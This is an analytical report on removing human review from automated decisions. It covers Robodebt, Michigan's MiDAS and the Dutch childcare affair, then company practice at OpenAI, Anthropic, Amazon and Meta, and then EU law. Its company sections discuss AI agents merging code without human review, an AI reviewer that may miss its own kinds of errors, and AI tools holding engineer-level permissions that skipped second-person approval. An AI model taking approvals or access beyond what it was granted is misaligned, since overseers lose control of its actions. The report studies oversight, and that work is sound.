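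By 27 January 2017 the department had raised debts from averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. Over the life of the scheme the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. These totals appear in the Federal Court's latest judgment on the scheme, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026).

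The Royal Commission thought much of this resulted from removing the officers. It found no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts during the online phase (quoted in Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023, *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*). It also said that "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did" (quoted in IDM, *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*).

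In the scheme's first year, from July 2015, staff worked through 100,000 discrepancies by hand using the new approach, because the online system was not yet ready. They too relied on the employer's figure to raise a debt if the person did not reply. Even with staff doing the work, the process could produce the same false debts because it no longer included the old enquiries to employers. The earlier process had protected people because officers had a duty to find out what really happened and the power to make an employer answer.

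The change also differed from the kind of redesign Hammer recommended. Ford could stop matching invoices because a clerk at the dock checked the goods. To do the equivalent, the Australian department would have collected dated pay records from employers before raising any debt. Instead, it removed its source of dated records and continued to demand payment.

Robodebt didn't even save labour. The Royal Commission described its online component as an abject failure, and the department had to bring in many temporary workers to deal with enquiries. The government had expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years from the package of measures that included Robodebt. Murray and colleagues put the eventual cost at A$565 million before a further settlement in 2026.

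### Why it took more than four years to stop

People noticed the problem early and kept noticing it.

| When | Who raised the problem | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers inside the Department of Social Services | Sent Cabinet a proposal that did not mention averaging |
| December 2016 and January 2017 | Recipients, journalists and the Australian Council of Social Service | Defended the scheme and attacked its critics |
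| During the scheme | Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal | Corrected the individual cases and otherwise ignored the rulings |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm, in draft advice | Never had the advice finalised or acted on it |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General | Settled a court case and stopped relying on averaging alone that November |

The scheme therefore ran for almost three years after newspapers reported its failures. The government later refunded or cancelled the debts, and a first class-action settlement distributed about A$112 million in 2022. The 2026 settlement adds A$475 million in compensation. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the law firm running the settlement expects to start paying individually assessed claims in mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

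Some officials raised concerns, as defenders of human oversight hope they will. The lawyers at Social Services warned that averaging might be unlawful, and a policy adviser gave a similar warning at the same time. Other officials bypassed them. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a senior official at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services staff while the two departments were preparing the proposal for ministers. The Anti-Corruption Commission cleared four of the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it.

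The courts' view of what officials knew also changed. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Murphy (2021) called Robodebt "a massive failure of public administration" but saw little evidence that ministers and senior officials had actually known it was unlawful, and thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy. After the Royal Commission uncovered new documents and testimony, Beach wrote that if the lack of a legal basis was not clear in March 2015, it certainly was by 2017. He allowed the claimants to add a claim of misfeasance in public office, meaning deliberate or reckless abuse of official power, but the case settled before that claim went to trial.

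An outsider should have stopped the scheme in 2017, when the Ombudsman investigated it. Glenn criticised the confusing letters and poor planning, but concluded that the debts were accurate, given the information the department had when it made each decision. The debt of the woman in the example was accurate in that sense, because the department had stopped asking employers for payslips and so had none for her.

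Glenn was also reassured that about 20% of cases ended with no debt after contact with the person, much the same as under the old manual process. But this comparison doesn't cover people who never got in touch, and they were the ones whose income the system averaged without any correction.

The anti-corruption commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had also intentionally misled the Ombudsman's office during the investigation, according to independent member of parliament Kate Chaney's *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026). For years afterwards, ministers and officials cited the Ombudsman's report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

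Australia's experience is a reason not to rely on institutional oversight alone. The country had an ombudsman, a tribunal, an information commissioner and a legal services office, but the Royal Commission found that none of them had hindered the scheme. Requiring agencies to justify an algorithm before using it, as Green proposes, might have exposed the use of averaging, but only if the justification had mentioned it. Tribunal members understood the fault, but their first-level rulings were not public, so the department could lose the same argument repeatedly without other claimants finding out.

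### Fraud findings in Michigan

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system called MiDAS to identify fraud by people claiming unemployment benefits and to set their penalties. MiDAS flagged 53,633 fraud cases, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that innocent people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars.

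The agency later re-examined about 50,000 of the cases, involving some 40,000 people, which allows a rough comparison between decisions made with and without staff. The computer alone had decided more than 20,000 cases, and state reviewers found that 93% of the findings they checked were wrong. Staff had played some part in the other 28,000 or so. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that by May 2017 the agency had re-examined 14,454 of these and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%.

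The error rate was about half as high when staff were involved. Staff may have caught many of the computer's mistakes, but nobody assigned the cases at random, and the ones that reached staff may have had stronger evidence. The process with staff was still a bad one, because it wrongly accused nearly one person in two.

Averaging also caused much of the staff-assisted error. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter and then lost the job would appear to have earned $500 in each of the 13 weeks, including eight weeks on benefits. This looked like undeclared work to the agency. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

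Without the averaging cases, about 1,900 reversals remain, or 13% of the cases re-examined. Most of these involved information that the agency did not have when it made its decision. This suggests that the staff's main weakness was following a bad rule, as also happened in the manual phase of Robodebt.

Not every reversal means the person was innocent. After the Labor Department's decision, the agency had to drop an averaging case unless the employer provided a weekly breakdown of wages, and many employers didn't. The agency had upheld just over half of the staff-assisted cases it had re-examined, so Bridge Michigan overstates the result when it describes all 40,000 people as having made valid claims.

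MiDAS also had a technical fault. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* explains that records obtained by the Detroit Free Press pointed to a major problem with importing data, so the system often accused people without all the information it needed. A caseworker might have asked for the missing information before making a finding.

Appeals did reveal the problem. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld. The later re-examination produced almost exactly the same figure, even though appeals might exaggerate the error rate because innocent people have more reason to appeal. An agency that had tracked its appeal results could therefore have had a good estimate much sooner.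 But the auditor also found that the agency had failed to give people proper notice in 2014, which kept them from appealing in time.

The agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases alone in August 2015, after 22 months. In May 2017 it still had to re-examine about half of the staff-assisted cases. Claimants sued, and in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) the Michigan Supreme Court held that they could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process. The agency later awarded a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS, which had cost $47 million.

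### Officials who kept reviewing

The Dutch childcare benefits affair is harder for defenders of existing review to explain, because officials kept looking at the files throughout. The tax authorities used a risk classification model, which scored benefit applications by their risk of inaccuracy (Amnesty International, *Xenophobic Machines*, 2021). One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen (DutchNews.nl, 2021). The model also adjusted itself over time, and it flagged people without Dutch nationality more often.

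When the model flagged someone as a fraud risk, an official had to review the case manually. According to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), the official could see that the score was high but had no information about why. It was therefore hard for officials to judge whether the suspicion was reasonable. They could look for something wrong in the file, and might well find it if the benefit claim was complicated.

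Even officials who understood every score would have had trouble seeing the discrimination from individual files. Suppose 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch parents apply, and one application in ten contains a mistake in both groups. The model flags 100 Dutch applications and 300 non-Dutch ones, and within each group it is no better than chance at finding mistakes. Reviewers who make no errors will find ten mistakes among the Dutch parents and 30 among the others. Every finding is correct, but non-Dutch parents are three times as likely to face one. Three-quarters of the confirmed cases will be non-Dutch, so if the model then learns from those cases, it may flag even more non-Dutch parents.

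Someone would have to check a random sample of unflagged applications to discover that the two groups made the same number of mistakes, and this was not part of the reviewers' job. The example therefore supports the third position, that reviewing single decisions is the wrong safeguard for some kinds of harm. It also supports keeping some people whose job is to look at the whole set of cases.

Better access to the model might not have been enough, because officials shared its assumptions, and Landau's argument for a second check requires diversity. After the tax authorities suspected some people with links to a particular nationality of fraud, they also searched manually for all applicants of that nationality, as EDRi's *Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines* describes.

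The rules were also harsh. *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), a Dutch parliamentary committee's report, describes an all-or-nothing approach under which parents could have to repay a whole year's benefit because of a small shortfall in what they had paid or could prove. A reviewer who correctly found a minor mistake could ruin a family by applying the policy. Parents and their lawyers, journalists and members of parliament eventually exposed the affair, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

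### Discretion moves to the designers

The Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis had described the underlying change years earlier, in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002). In a street-level bureaucracy, officials deal with people directly and use their own judgement. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials still handle each case, but through a computer that structures their choices. In a system-level bureaucracy, software handles ordinary cases from start to finish, and the remaining staff build it, manage it or answer questions from the public.

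Bovens and Zouridis argue that as an agency moves through these stages, discretion passes from caseworkers to the people who turn the law into software. An Australian compliance officer could decide that an average looked wrong for a particular waitress and ask her employer for details. Under Robodebt, whoever specified the rule had already made that decision for her and everyone else.

Applying one rule to everyone has advantages when the rule is correct, because it treats similar people alike. But the mistake in Robodebt's design affected hundreds of thousands of people, far more than one officer's mistake could have. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Royal Commission, which called the system "extremely rigid" because its rules stayed in force until a person changed them.

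On this account, an agency that moves decisions into software should shift much of its scrutiny to the people who design it. The Royal Commission wanted agencies to make business rules and algorithms available for independent experts to examine. An outsider could have quickly shown the flaw in averaging using one casual worker's payslips.

The Dutch reviewers fit the screen-level stage. They still reviewed files and had formal responsibility, but the model's designers had chosen whose files they saw. An organisation can therefore keep every reviewer and still take an important part of the decision away from them.

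### The US federal government since 2025

On a larger scale, the US federal government has since been cutting staff while speeding up its use of AI. In The Regulatory Review's *Challenges of the Chainsaw Approach to Public Sector Automation*, the law professor Michael Karanicolas argues that agencies are giving up a generation's worth of expertise in favour of automated systems. Elon Musk, the person most associated with the cuts, claimed that AI could painlessly take over a large share of federal work.

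President Trump repealed his predecessor's executive order on AI safety evaluations on his first day in office. In an April 2025 memorandum, the White House budget office pressed agencies to adopt AI faster and gave them until the following year to put minimum safeguards in place. There were also mass layoffs.

The effects on decisions are much less clear. Karanicolas makes a legal and institutional argument and gives no error rates. To compare the federal cuts with Robodebt or MiDAS, you would need to know which checks the departing staff did, whether AI took them over or they lapsed, and how often appeals now succeed. The fall in headcount is not enough to judge the effects, because some of those who left may have done work that was not needed, while a small team that lost three people may have been the only one that understood a particular benefit.

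It may also be too early to know. Michigan's 93% error rate became public about three years and two months after MiDAS started. If a federal agency began automating a similar process in February 2025, its error rate would become public in April 2028 on the same timetable.

Karanicolas raises two further risks that the older cases make plausible. One is that agencies will struggle to evaluate AI systems that have replaced their experienced staff. Michigan at least had people who could re-examine tens of thousands of cases. The other is that a court ruling against one AI-assisted enforcement decision could cast doubt on years of similar decisions, much as one faulty assumption undermined Robodebt debts across the country. He suggests that agencies plan how they would retire an AI system, which is a form of fallback capacity.

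### How far the cases generalise

| Case | Job removed or kept | Who noticed the failure | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Removed: contacting people and getting employers' records before raising a debt | Government lawyers before it began, then recipients, journalists and tribunal members | Four years and four months to stop, with compensation continuing into 2028 |
| MiDAS | Removed in more than 20,000 cases: any staff decision on fraud | Claimants who appealed, journalists and the state auditor | 22 months to stop, with re-examination unfinished after three and a half years |
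| Dutch childcare benefits | Kept: manual review of flagged files | Parents and their lawyers, journalists and members of parliament | Years, ending in the government's resignation in January 2021 |
| US federal government | Staff cut, but it is unclear which checks went with them | Not yet known | Not yet known |

These cases show that removing a check can do great harm, sometimes for years, but they don't show how often this happens, because royal commissions are set up to investigate failures. If 100 agencies dropped a check and five caused a scandal, investigators might examine all five and none of the other 95. Every well-documented case would then be a failure, even though most of the changes had gone well.

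The agencies in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands were all accusing people of owing money or committing fraud, which many organisations don't do, and the people had limited means to challenge the accusations. The cases are therefore strong evidence against removing checks on such accusations, but weaker evidence about software that approves small awards or finds missing pages in a permit application.

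The technology was also different. Robodebt followed fixed rules and did not learn from data, and averaging wages over a quarter is hardly more sophisticated. The Dutch model did learn from data, but it produced risk scores rather than draft decisions. Murray and colleagues point out that Robodebt's harms were entirely predictable because its algorithm was so simple. If a current language model could read a resignation letter dated in December, it might well detect that the woman in the example had stopped working.

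AI might also make mistakes that are harder to recognise. Thousands of Australians had the same complaint because one rule had produced all their debts, and journalists could explain it in a sentence. If an AI system misreads one person's payslip, overlooks another's tenancy agreement and invents a condition for a third, each will have a different complaint. Their appeals may all succeed without anyone realising that the errors share a cause, unless the organisation has kept someone whose job is to read the appeals together.

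## What companies and AI developers have done

The Australian and Michigan agencies took years to correct their errors, but a software team can sometimes correct one in minutes. One team at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, treated this speed as a reason to stop requiring human review. Other companies have removed people from a process and later brought some of them back.

### A million lines of code without required review

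*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an experiment at OpenAI in which Codex, the company's programming agent, wrote everything in a code repository, including the tests and documentation. Three engineers started with an empty repository in late August 2025. Five months later it held about a million lines, and the team, which had grown to seven, had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Hundreds of OpenAI's staff had used the resulting product, an internal test version. Lopopolo estimates that writing it by hand would have taken ten times as long.

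People could review pull requests but did not have to. Codex checked its own changes, asked other agents to review them, and kept revising until those agents approved. The team merged 3.5 pull requests a day for each engineer. Each added about 670 lines on average, for a daily total of roughly 2,300 lines per engineer. At 400 lines an hour, reading them all would have taken each engineer almost six hours a day.

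The repository also had few blocking gates, which are checks a change must pass before it can be merged. If a test failed intermittently, the team often reran it later instead of holding up the change. Lopopolo reasons that agents produce far more than people can look at, so "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive." Lopopolo adds that the same policy would be irresponsible in a team that produced much less.

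Suppose one change in ten contains a bug that takes $30 of staff and computer time to fix afterwards. Skipping review then costs an average of $3 a change. A half-hour check by an engineer who costs $100 an hour would cost $50, so it would not be worth doing even if it caught every bug. But if the same bug stopped a shop from taking payments and lost it $20,000 in sales, skipping review would cost an average of $2,000 a change, and the $50 check would be well worth doing.

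The team kept some checks in place by setting strict rules about which parts of the program could depend on which others, and software rejected any change that broke them. Lopopolo says that companies usually postpone such rules until they have hundreds of engineers. Enforcing the rules automatically seems to fit Hammer's idea of building control into the process.

Codex could not use decisions that people had made in a chat or kept in their heads, so the engineers also recorded these in the repository. An agent regularly searched for pages that had gone out of date. The benefits office could do the same with some of what its reviewers tell each other informally.

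Small mistakes still accumulated. Codex copied bad patterns already in the code, and for a while the team spent every Friday cleaning these up. The engineers later wrote their standards into the repository and had agents look for code that didn't follow them. A person can review most of the resulting fixes in under a minute.

Lopopolo warns readers not to assume that other projects could work this way without a similar investment in structure and tools, and does not know whether the code will stay coherent over several years. The experiment is also weak evidence about removing oversight, because the team started from nothing and had no existing oversight to remove or long-standing customers to let down. Lopopolo gives no count of bugs or outages, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in the experiment because it sells Codex.

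### Anthropic's automated reviewer

Anthropic added a check before code could be merged. According to its report *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, its AI model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

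Anthropic uses Amdahl's law to explain its bottleneck in human review. The law holds that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. Suppose a change used to take four days to write and one day to review. If AI makes the writing eight times faster, the change takes a day and a half instead of five days, so the whole process is only 3.3 times as fast. If review still takes a day, even instant writing would make the process only five times as fast.

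At Anthropic, Claude now checks each proposed code change for bugs and security flaws before it can be merged. The company tested this reviewer on past changes and estimated that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its website for using Claude.

All of those bugs had got past the checks Anthropic had at the time. The estimate therefore comes close to measuring what an extra check adds, which Landau's argument for redundancy depends on. For every 30 bugs that caused incidents, the automated reviewer would have stopped about ten.

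A manager can't tell from this estimate whether the software could replace the human reviewers. The reviewers might have stopped another 300 bugs that never caused an incident, and the estimate doesn't cover how many of those the software would have found. It also leaves out false alarms. If the software raised 50 false warnings for every real bug, engineers would probably start ignoring it.

The reviewer may also do worse on newer code. Anthropic presents the result as Claude catching mistakes its engineers had missed, but Claude now writes most of the code it reviews. If it tends to overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes, the two stages will fail together more often than they did in the test.

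Some of what the company lost is harder to measure. One employee recalled that asking colleagues for small favours, such as help with a script, had created "a little mutual awareness". People now ask Claude instead. Another described days when everything breaks and they realise they no longer know what they have been doing. These are two people's impressions, but defenders of existing oversight worry about losing similar unwritten functions.

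Anthropic and OpenAI are reporting on tools they sell, so their accounts deserve less weight than the company records that He and colleagues analysed. After incidents in mid-2026 involving their AI agents, both companies paused some of their work and added safeguards.

### Amazon's outages

In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that during one of them shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for six hours. Amazon could not recover every lost order by repairing the software.

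The Financial Times reported that AI was partly to blame. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, the newspaper also reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president at Amazon, planned to require junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon disputes much of this.

| Question | Press reports based on internal documents | Amazon's answer |
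|---|---|---|
| Did AI contribute to the incidents? | A draft named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, but the final version did not | AI tools played a part in only one of the recent incidents, and AI-written code in none |
| What happened in that incident? | The draft described a general pattern | An engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki |
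| Did Amazon add approvals? | Yes, a senior sign-off for junior and mid-level engineers | No |

The reporters had seen internal documents, and Amazon has an interest in protecting its AI products. But whoever deleted the line from the draft may have been correcting an error. According to CNBC, Treadwell also wrote that the company had not fully established safeguards for generative AI and would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shop, which could mean a sign-off or extra automated tests. *Governing AI Agents*, a commentary from Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, treats the senior reviews as fact and recommends something similar to other companies, although Amazon denies having such a rule.

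Even by Amazon's own account, its systems let an engineer's error spread further than it should have. Limiting how much of the site one change could affect would have helped, whether the bad advice came from an AI tool or a colleague. Searching for outdated pages, as OpenAI's team did, would also have helped.

Amazon had earlier had a similar argument with the Financial Times about its cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services. The technology site Futurism reports that employees described two outages involving AI tools. In both, engineers had made changes without the approval from a second person that Amazon normally required. The employees said that the company treated the tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same permissions. According to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*, Amazon blamed one limited disruption, in December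 2025, on misconfigured access controls, which it said could have caused the same problem with any tool. Amazon denied that the other event had affected the cloud business.

If the employees are right, a company can lose a sign-off without deciding to abolish it. For example, the benefits office might have a written rule that a second reviewer must approve any payment above $5,000, but rely only on custom to enforce it. If the office then gave an AI system a senior reviewer's login, the system could approve those payments alone, even though the rule hadn't changed.

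Senior engineers would also need time to review the changes they sign off. If one senior engineer approved changes for eight junior colleagues, and each produced 3.5 a day, as OpenAI's engineers did, reviewing all 28 at 15 minutes each would take seven hours. The senior engineer would soon have to skim, unless sign-off were required only for the parts of the site where a mistake does the most damage.

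Amazon's engineering leaders have since urged every developer to learn to use AI, but they prefer to judge developers by long-term outcomes. They explain this in a memo that the company published on 27 October, which Terkowitz (2026) introduces in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. They call measures such as AI usage and the number of code changes and reviews deeply flawed, although they also find that these measures have so far tracked useful results quite well.

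A reviewer whose manager counts completed reviews has a reason to approve work without reading it. Long-term outcomes are a better target, but according to the memo they can appear late and be hard to separate from other trends. A team that judged its reviewers only by outages might learn that they had stopped reading only after an outage.

### Meta's product reviews

Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Before it launched a new feature, its staff used to assess whether the feature might violate privacy, harm children or spread false or toxic content. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (2025) cites internal documents showing that the company planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments.

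Under the old process, risk assessors had to approve an update before it could reach users. Now the product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases receives an "instant decision", which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team itself then confirms that it has done so. People no longer review projects by default, but they still review some, for example when the risks are new or the team wants more advice.

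Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions and would audit them, while people would still handle novel and complex issues. The documents showed that it was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, later told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". He described a system that applies rules people have written, such as when a product must delete data, and passes anything the rules do not cover to a person.

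Software can apply a written deletion rule to every product, whereas a tired assessor may forget it. Katie Harbath, a former public policy director at Facebook, told NPR that automation could reduce duplicated work, as long as people still checked the system.

But the team that wants to launch a feature now has more say over whether anyone else examines it, an important change that Sherman's distinction between AI and human-written rules leaves out. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, pointed out that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta judges them partly on how quickly they launch products. He said some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. Ford's clerk at the loading dock could count the parts in a delivery, but the answers to a questionnaire about a new feature depend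 on what the feature's designers know and choose to mention.

How much Meta's audits protect users depends on how many decisions they cover. Suppose software handles 900 assessments and misses a serious risk in nine of them. If auditors examine a random 5% and recognise every mistake they see, they have only a 37% chance of finding any of the nine. They would do better to concentrate on products that are for children or use location data. Neither NPR nor IAPP gives an error rate for the old reviews or the new process, so it is hard to tell which protects users better.

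The reviews existed partly because regulators had demanded them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had supervised Meta since an agreement in 2012. CPO Magazine's *Meta Announces New Layoff of Privacy Compliance Employees* reports that Meta violated that agreement and settled in 2019, with a $5 billion fine. The settlement required Meta to set up its risk organisation in its current form and makes some roles and practices compulsory until 2039.

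Meta had told IAPP's members that its changes had nothing to do with replacing human reviews. But on 29 October 2025, its chief privacy officer for products, Michel Protti, told staff in the risk division that the company would cut jobs there, largely because it was moving from manual to automated review. Sources told the New York Times that at least 100 privacy compliance staff were losing their jobs or moving to other ones. Protti also wrote in his memo that automation would free teams for the hardest problems. That may be true for those who stayed, but for the office in the earlier example, the case is a warning that time saved by automation can quickly lead to job cuts.

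### Companies that hired people again

Some companies have returned work to people after giving it to AI. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, relied heavily on a chatbot for customer service but began recruiting human staff again in 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire*. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged that the company had gone too far in using the chatbot to cut costs. Klarna still uses AI for routine questions and sends more complicated ones to people.

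After introducing a voice bot, Commonwealth Bank of Australia decided to cut 45 customer-service jobs, but it reversed the decision in August 2025. The bank had said the bot reduced the number of calls, while the Finance Sector Union said calls were increasing and team leaders were having to answer the phones. The bank then apologised and admitted that it had not properly assessed whether it still needed the roles.

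These staff did part of the work that the benefits office's reviewers do, because customers call when software has made a mistake about them. The bank's reversal also suggests that it helps to have someone outside management who can see the facts and has a reason to object. The staff could tell that customers were still calling, and the union could say so publicly.

Ford is a less clear example. IBTimes UK reports that Ford was disappointed with its AI tools for quality control, and that in June 2026 it announced it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers over three years. Some were former employees and others had worked for suppliers. Ford never said it had dismissed all 350 because of AI, so this is not a case of mass redundancies followed by rehiring. A spokesperson said AI had helped to improve quality when combined with the engineers' expertise. The case mainly supports keeping experienced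 people alongside automated checks, since they can find out why a check missed a defect.

The staffing firm Robert Half, which earns money when companies hire, surveyed 2,000 US hiring managers about whether their organisations had reversed such cuts. IBTimes UK reports that 32% said their organisations had removed a post or dismissed someone mainly because AI or automation had raised productivity, and had later refilled the post. The survey does not show what share of AI job cuts companies reversed, because a company that cut 100 posts and restored one would count the same as one that restored all 100.

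Among managers whose organisations had rehired, 40% cited institutional knowledge or context that AI could not replace, and 38% said the work needed more human oversight or quality control than they had expected. HRD's *How can employers gain trust of workers rehired after AI layoffs?* reports similar reasons, apparently from a companion survey in Canada, where 35% cited risk or compliance concerns that emerged without a person in the role and 33% cited burnout or strain among the remaining staff. Some organisations seem to have learned what a role involved only by removing it, although managers who want to refill a post also have an incentive to give these reasons.

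The survey by VentureBeat, a technology news site, suggests that some companies are becoming more cautious before they let AI agents act without human review. Its headline figure, which fell from 75% in July to 56% in August, combines two groups of respondents whose organisations deployed autonomous agents. In August, 32% already allowed certain low-risk agents or changes through without human review, and another 24% were building systems to allow this within a year. Plumb also reports that the share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

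The August survey had 140 respondents, of whom about 118 worked for organisations with autonomous agents. Even in a random sample of that size, the 56% would have a margin of error of about plus or minus nine percentage points. The respondents were VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, and different people answered in July. The change probably reflects more caution among this group, but it is weak evidence about companies in general.

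Among organisations that tested agents or AI features before release, 61% said that in the previous year at least one had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers. This is a good reason not to rely on those tests alone, but a weaker argument for human review, because a person might have missed the same fault.

### What an error costs and who pays

These companies differ in how easily they can undo a mistake and in who suffers from it first.

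| Case | Undoing an error | Who bears it first |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal product | Usually takes one more code change | The team and its colleagues |
| Amazon's checkout | Engineers can fix the code, but not recover every lost order | Shoppers, sellers and Amazon |
| Meta's new features | Meta can withdraw a feature, but not recall private data that others have copied | Users |
| Klarna's customer service | Requires new staff, and some customers may have left | Customers with unusual problems |

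An experiment is much easier to justify when the people taking the risk also hope to gain from it. OpenAI's employees knew they were using a test version and could complain to the people who made it. A claimant whose housing support stops cannot choose another benefits office, and may not know that an AI system drafted the letter.

A company also learns faster from mistakes that hurt its own business. Amazon lost sales while its checkout was down, and its engineers discussed the outages the following Tuesday. If a Meta feature reveals where someone lives to a violent former partner, the victim may never find out how it happened, and the product team may never hear about it. Regulators can make a company pay for some of the harm it does to others, as the FTC did when it fined Meta $5 billion, but the fine came seven years after the order that Meta had violated.

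Even a reversible error can do lasting harm if nobody notices it. Suppose the AI system underpays 50 families by $10 a week. The office could correct this with one payment to each family, but if nobody noticed the fault for a year, each family would have had to manage without $520. An office that relies on correcting errors later therefore needs a way to find them, such as checking a random sample of payments each week.

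The office could safely follow OpenAI's example for some of its work. If an AI system gets a name wrong in the minutes of a staff meeting, a colleague can correct it the next day. The office could reasonably treat reminders to send in a payslip the same way, provided that missing the deadline doesn't automatically end the claim. It should keep full human review of refusals. For work that falls between these cases, it could withdraw review in stages, but the team trying to clear the backlog should not decide which claims are low-risk. Claimants' advisers are likely to know, for example, that a two-week delay in a small payment can make someone miss their rent.

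## What the law requires

An organisation that wants to drop part of its oversight also has to check whether the law allows it. The benefits office would face different rules in the European Union, in the United Kingdom and as part of the US federal government, but none would require it to keep its present arrangement of ten reviewers.

### Decisions without a person in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way (text reproduced in The DPO Centre's *Article 22*). An organisation may fully automate such a decision only if a contract with the person makes this necessary, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards.

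A benefits office can rarely rely on contract or consent to justify automated decisions. It has no contract with claimants, and someone who cannot pay the rent is hardly free to refuse consent. It would therefore need a law that authorises automated decisions, and without one a person has to take part in every decision.

On a plain reading, this covers awards as well as refusals, since an award also has legal effects. If the office checked every refusal but only one award in ten, the other 216 awards a day would go out with no human involvement. Even this modest change would therefore need legal authority.

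Article 22 does not define human involvement. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities call for someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. A reviewer who approves files without reading them would not qualify. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further, holding that a German credit agency's score was itself an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on it. A court might say the same of an AI draft that reviewers almost always adopt, but it could also distinguish a draft produced in-house from a score bought from another company.

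If an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must provide the safeguards. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists human intervention as one possible safeguard.

Article 22 covers only solely automated decisions, which gives an office a reason to exaggerate what its reviewers do. Green found this weakness in rules of this kind.

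The European Commission's proposed changes to the GDPR were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### Overseers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. *Article 14*, in the official text provided by the European Commission, requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, spot malfunctions, interpret its output, override it in any given case and stop it safely. Suppliers must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

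Article 14 of the EU AI Act concerns what a person is able to do. It does not generally require anyone to examine each decision, so a small team that watches the system and can stop it, a "switch" in Baum and Laux's terms, might be enough. Article 22 of the GDPR might still prevent an office that could satisfy Article 14 this way from dismissing its reviewers.

The Act requires at least two competent people to each verify a match from remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd, before an organisation acts on it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement, if they consider it disproportionate, for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match can do particular harm.

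The European Commission's *Article 26* gives organisations that use high-risk systems their own duties. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, tell people when it helps make decisions about them, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. Under Article 86, someone who receives an adverse decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it. Otherwise, organisations can arrange their own staff and resources as they choose. Ten reviewers with 900 drafts a day could argue that they lack the necessary support, but the Act does not set a maximum number of files.

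These duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready, so the amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them a few days before. The new timetable is in EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

| Type of high-risk system | When the duties start |
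|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as benefits, hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 |
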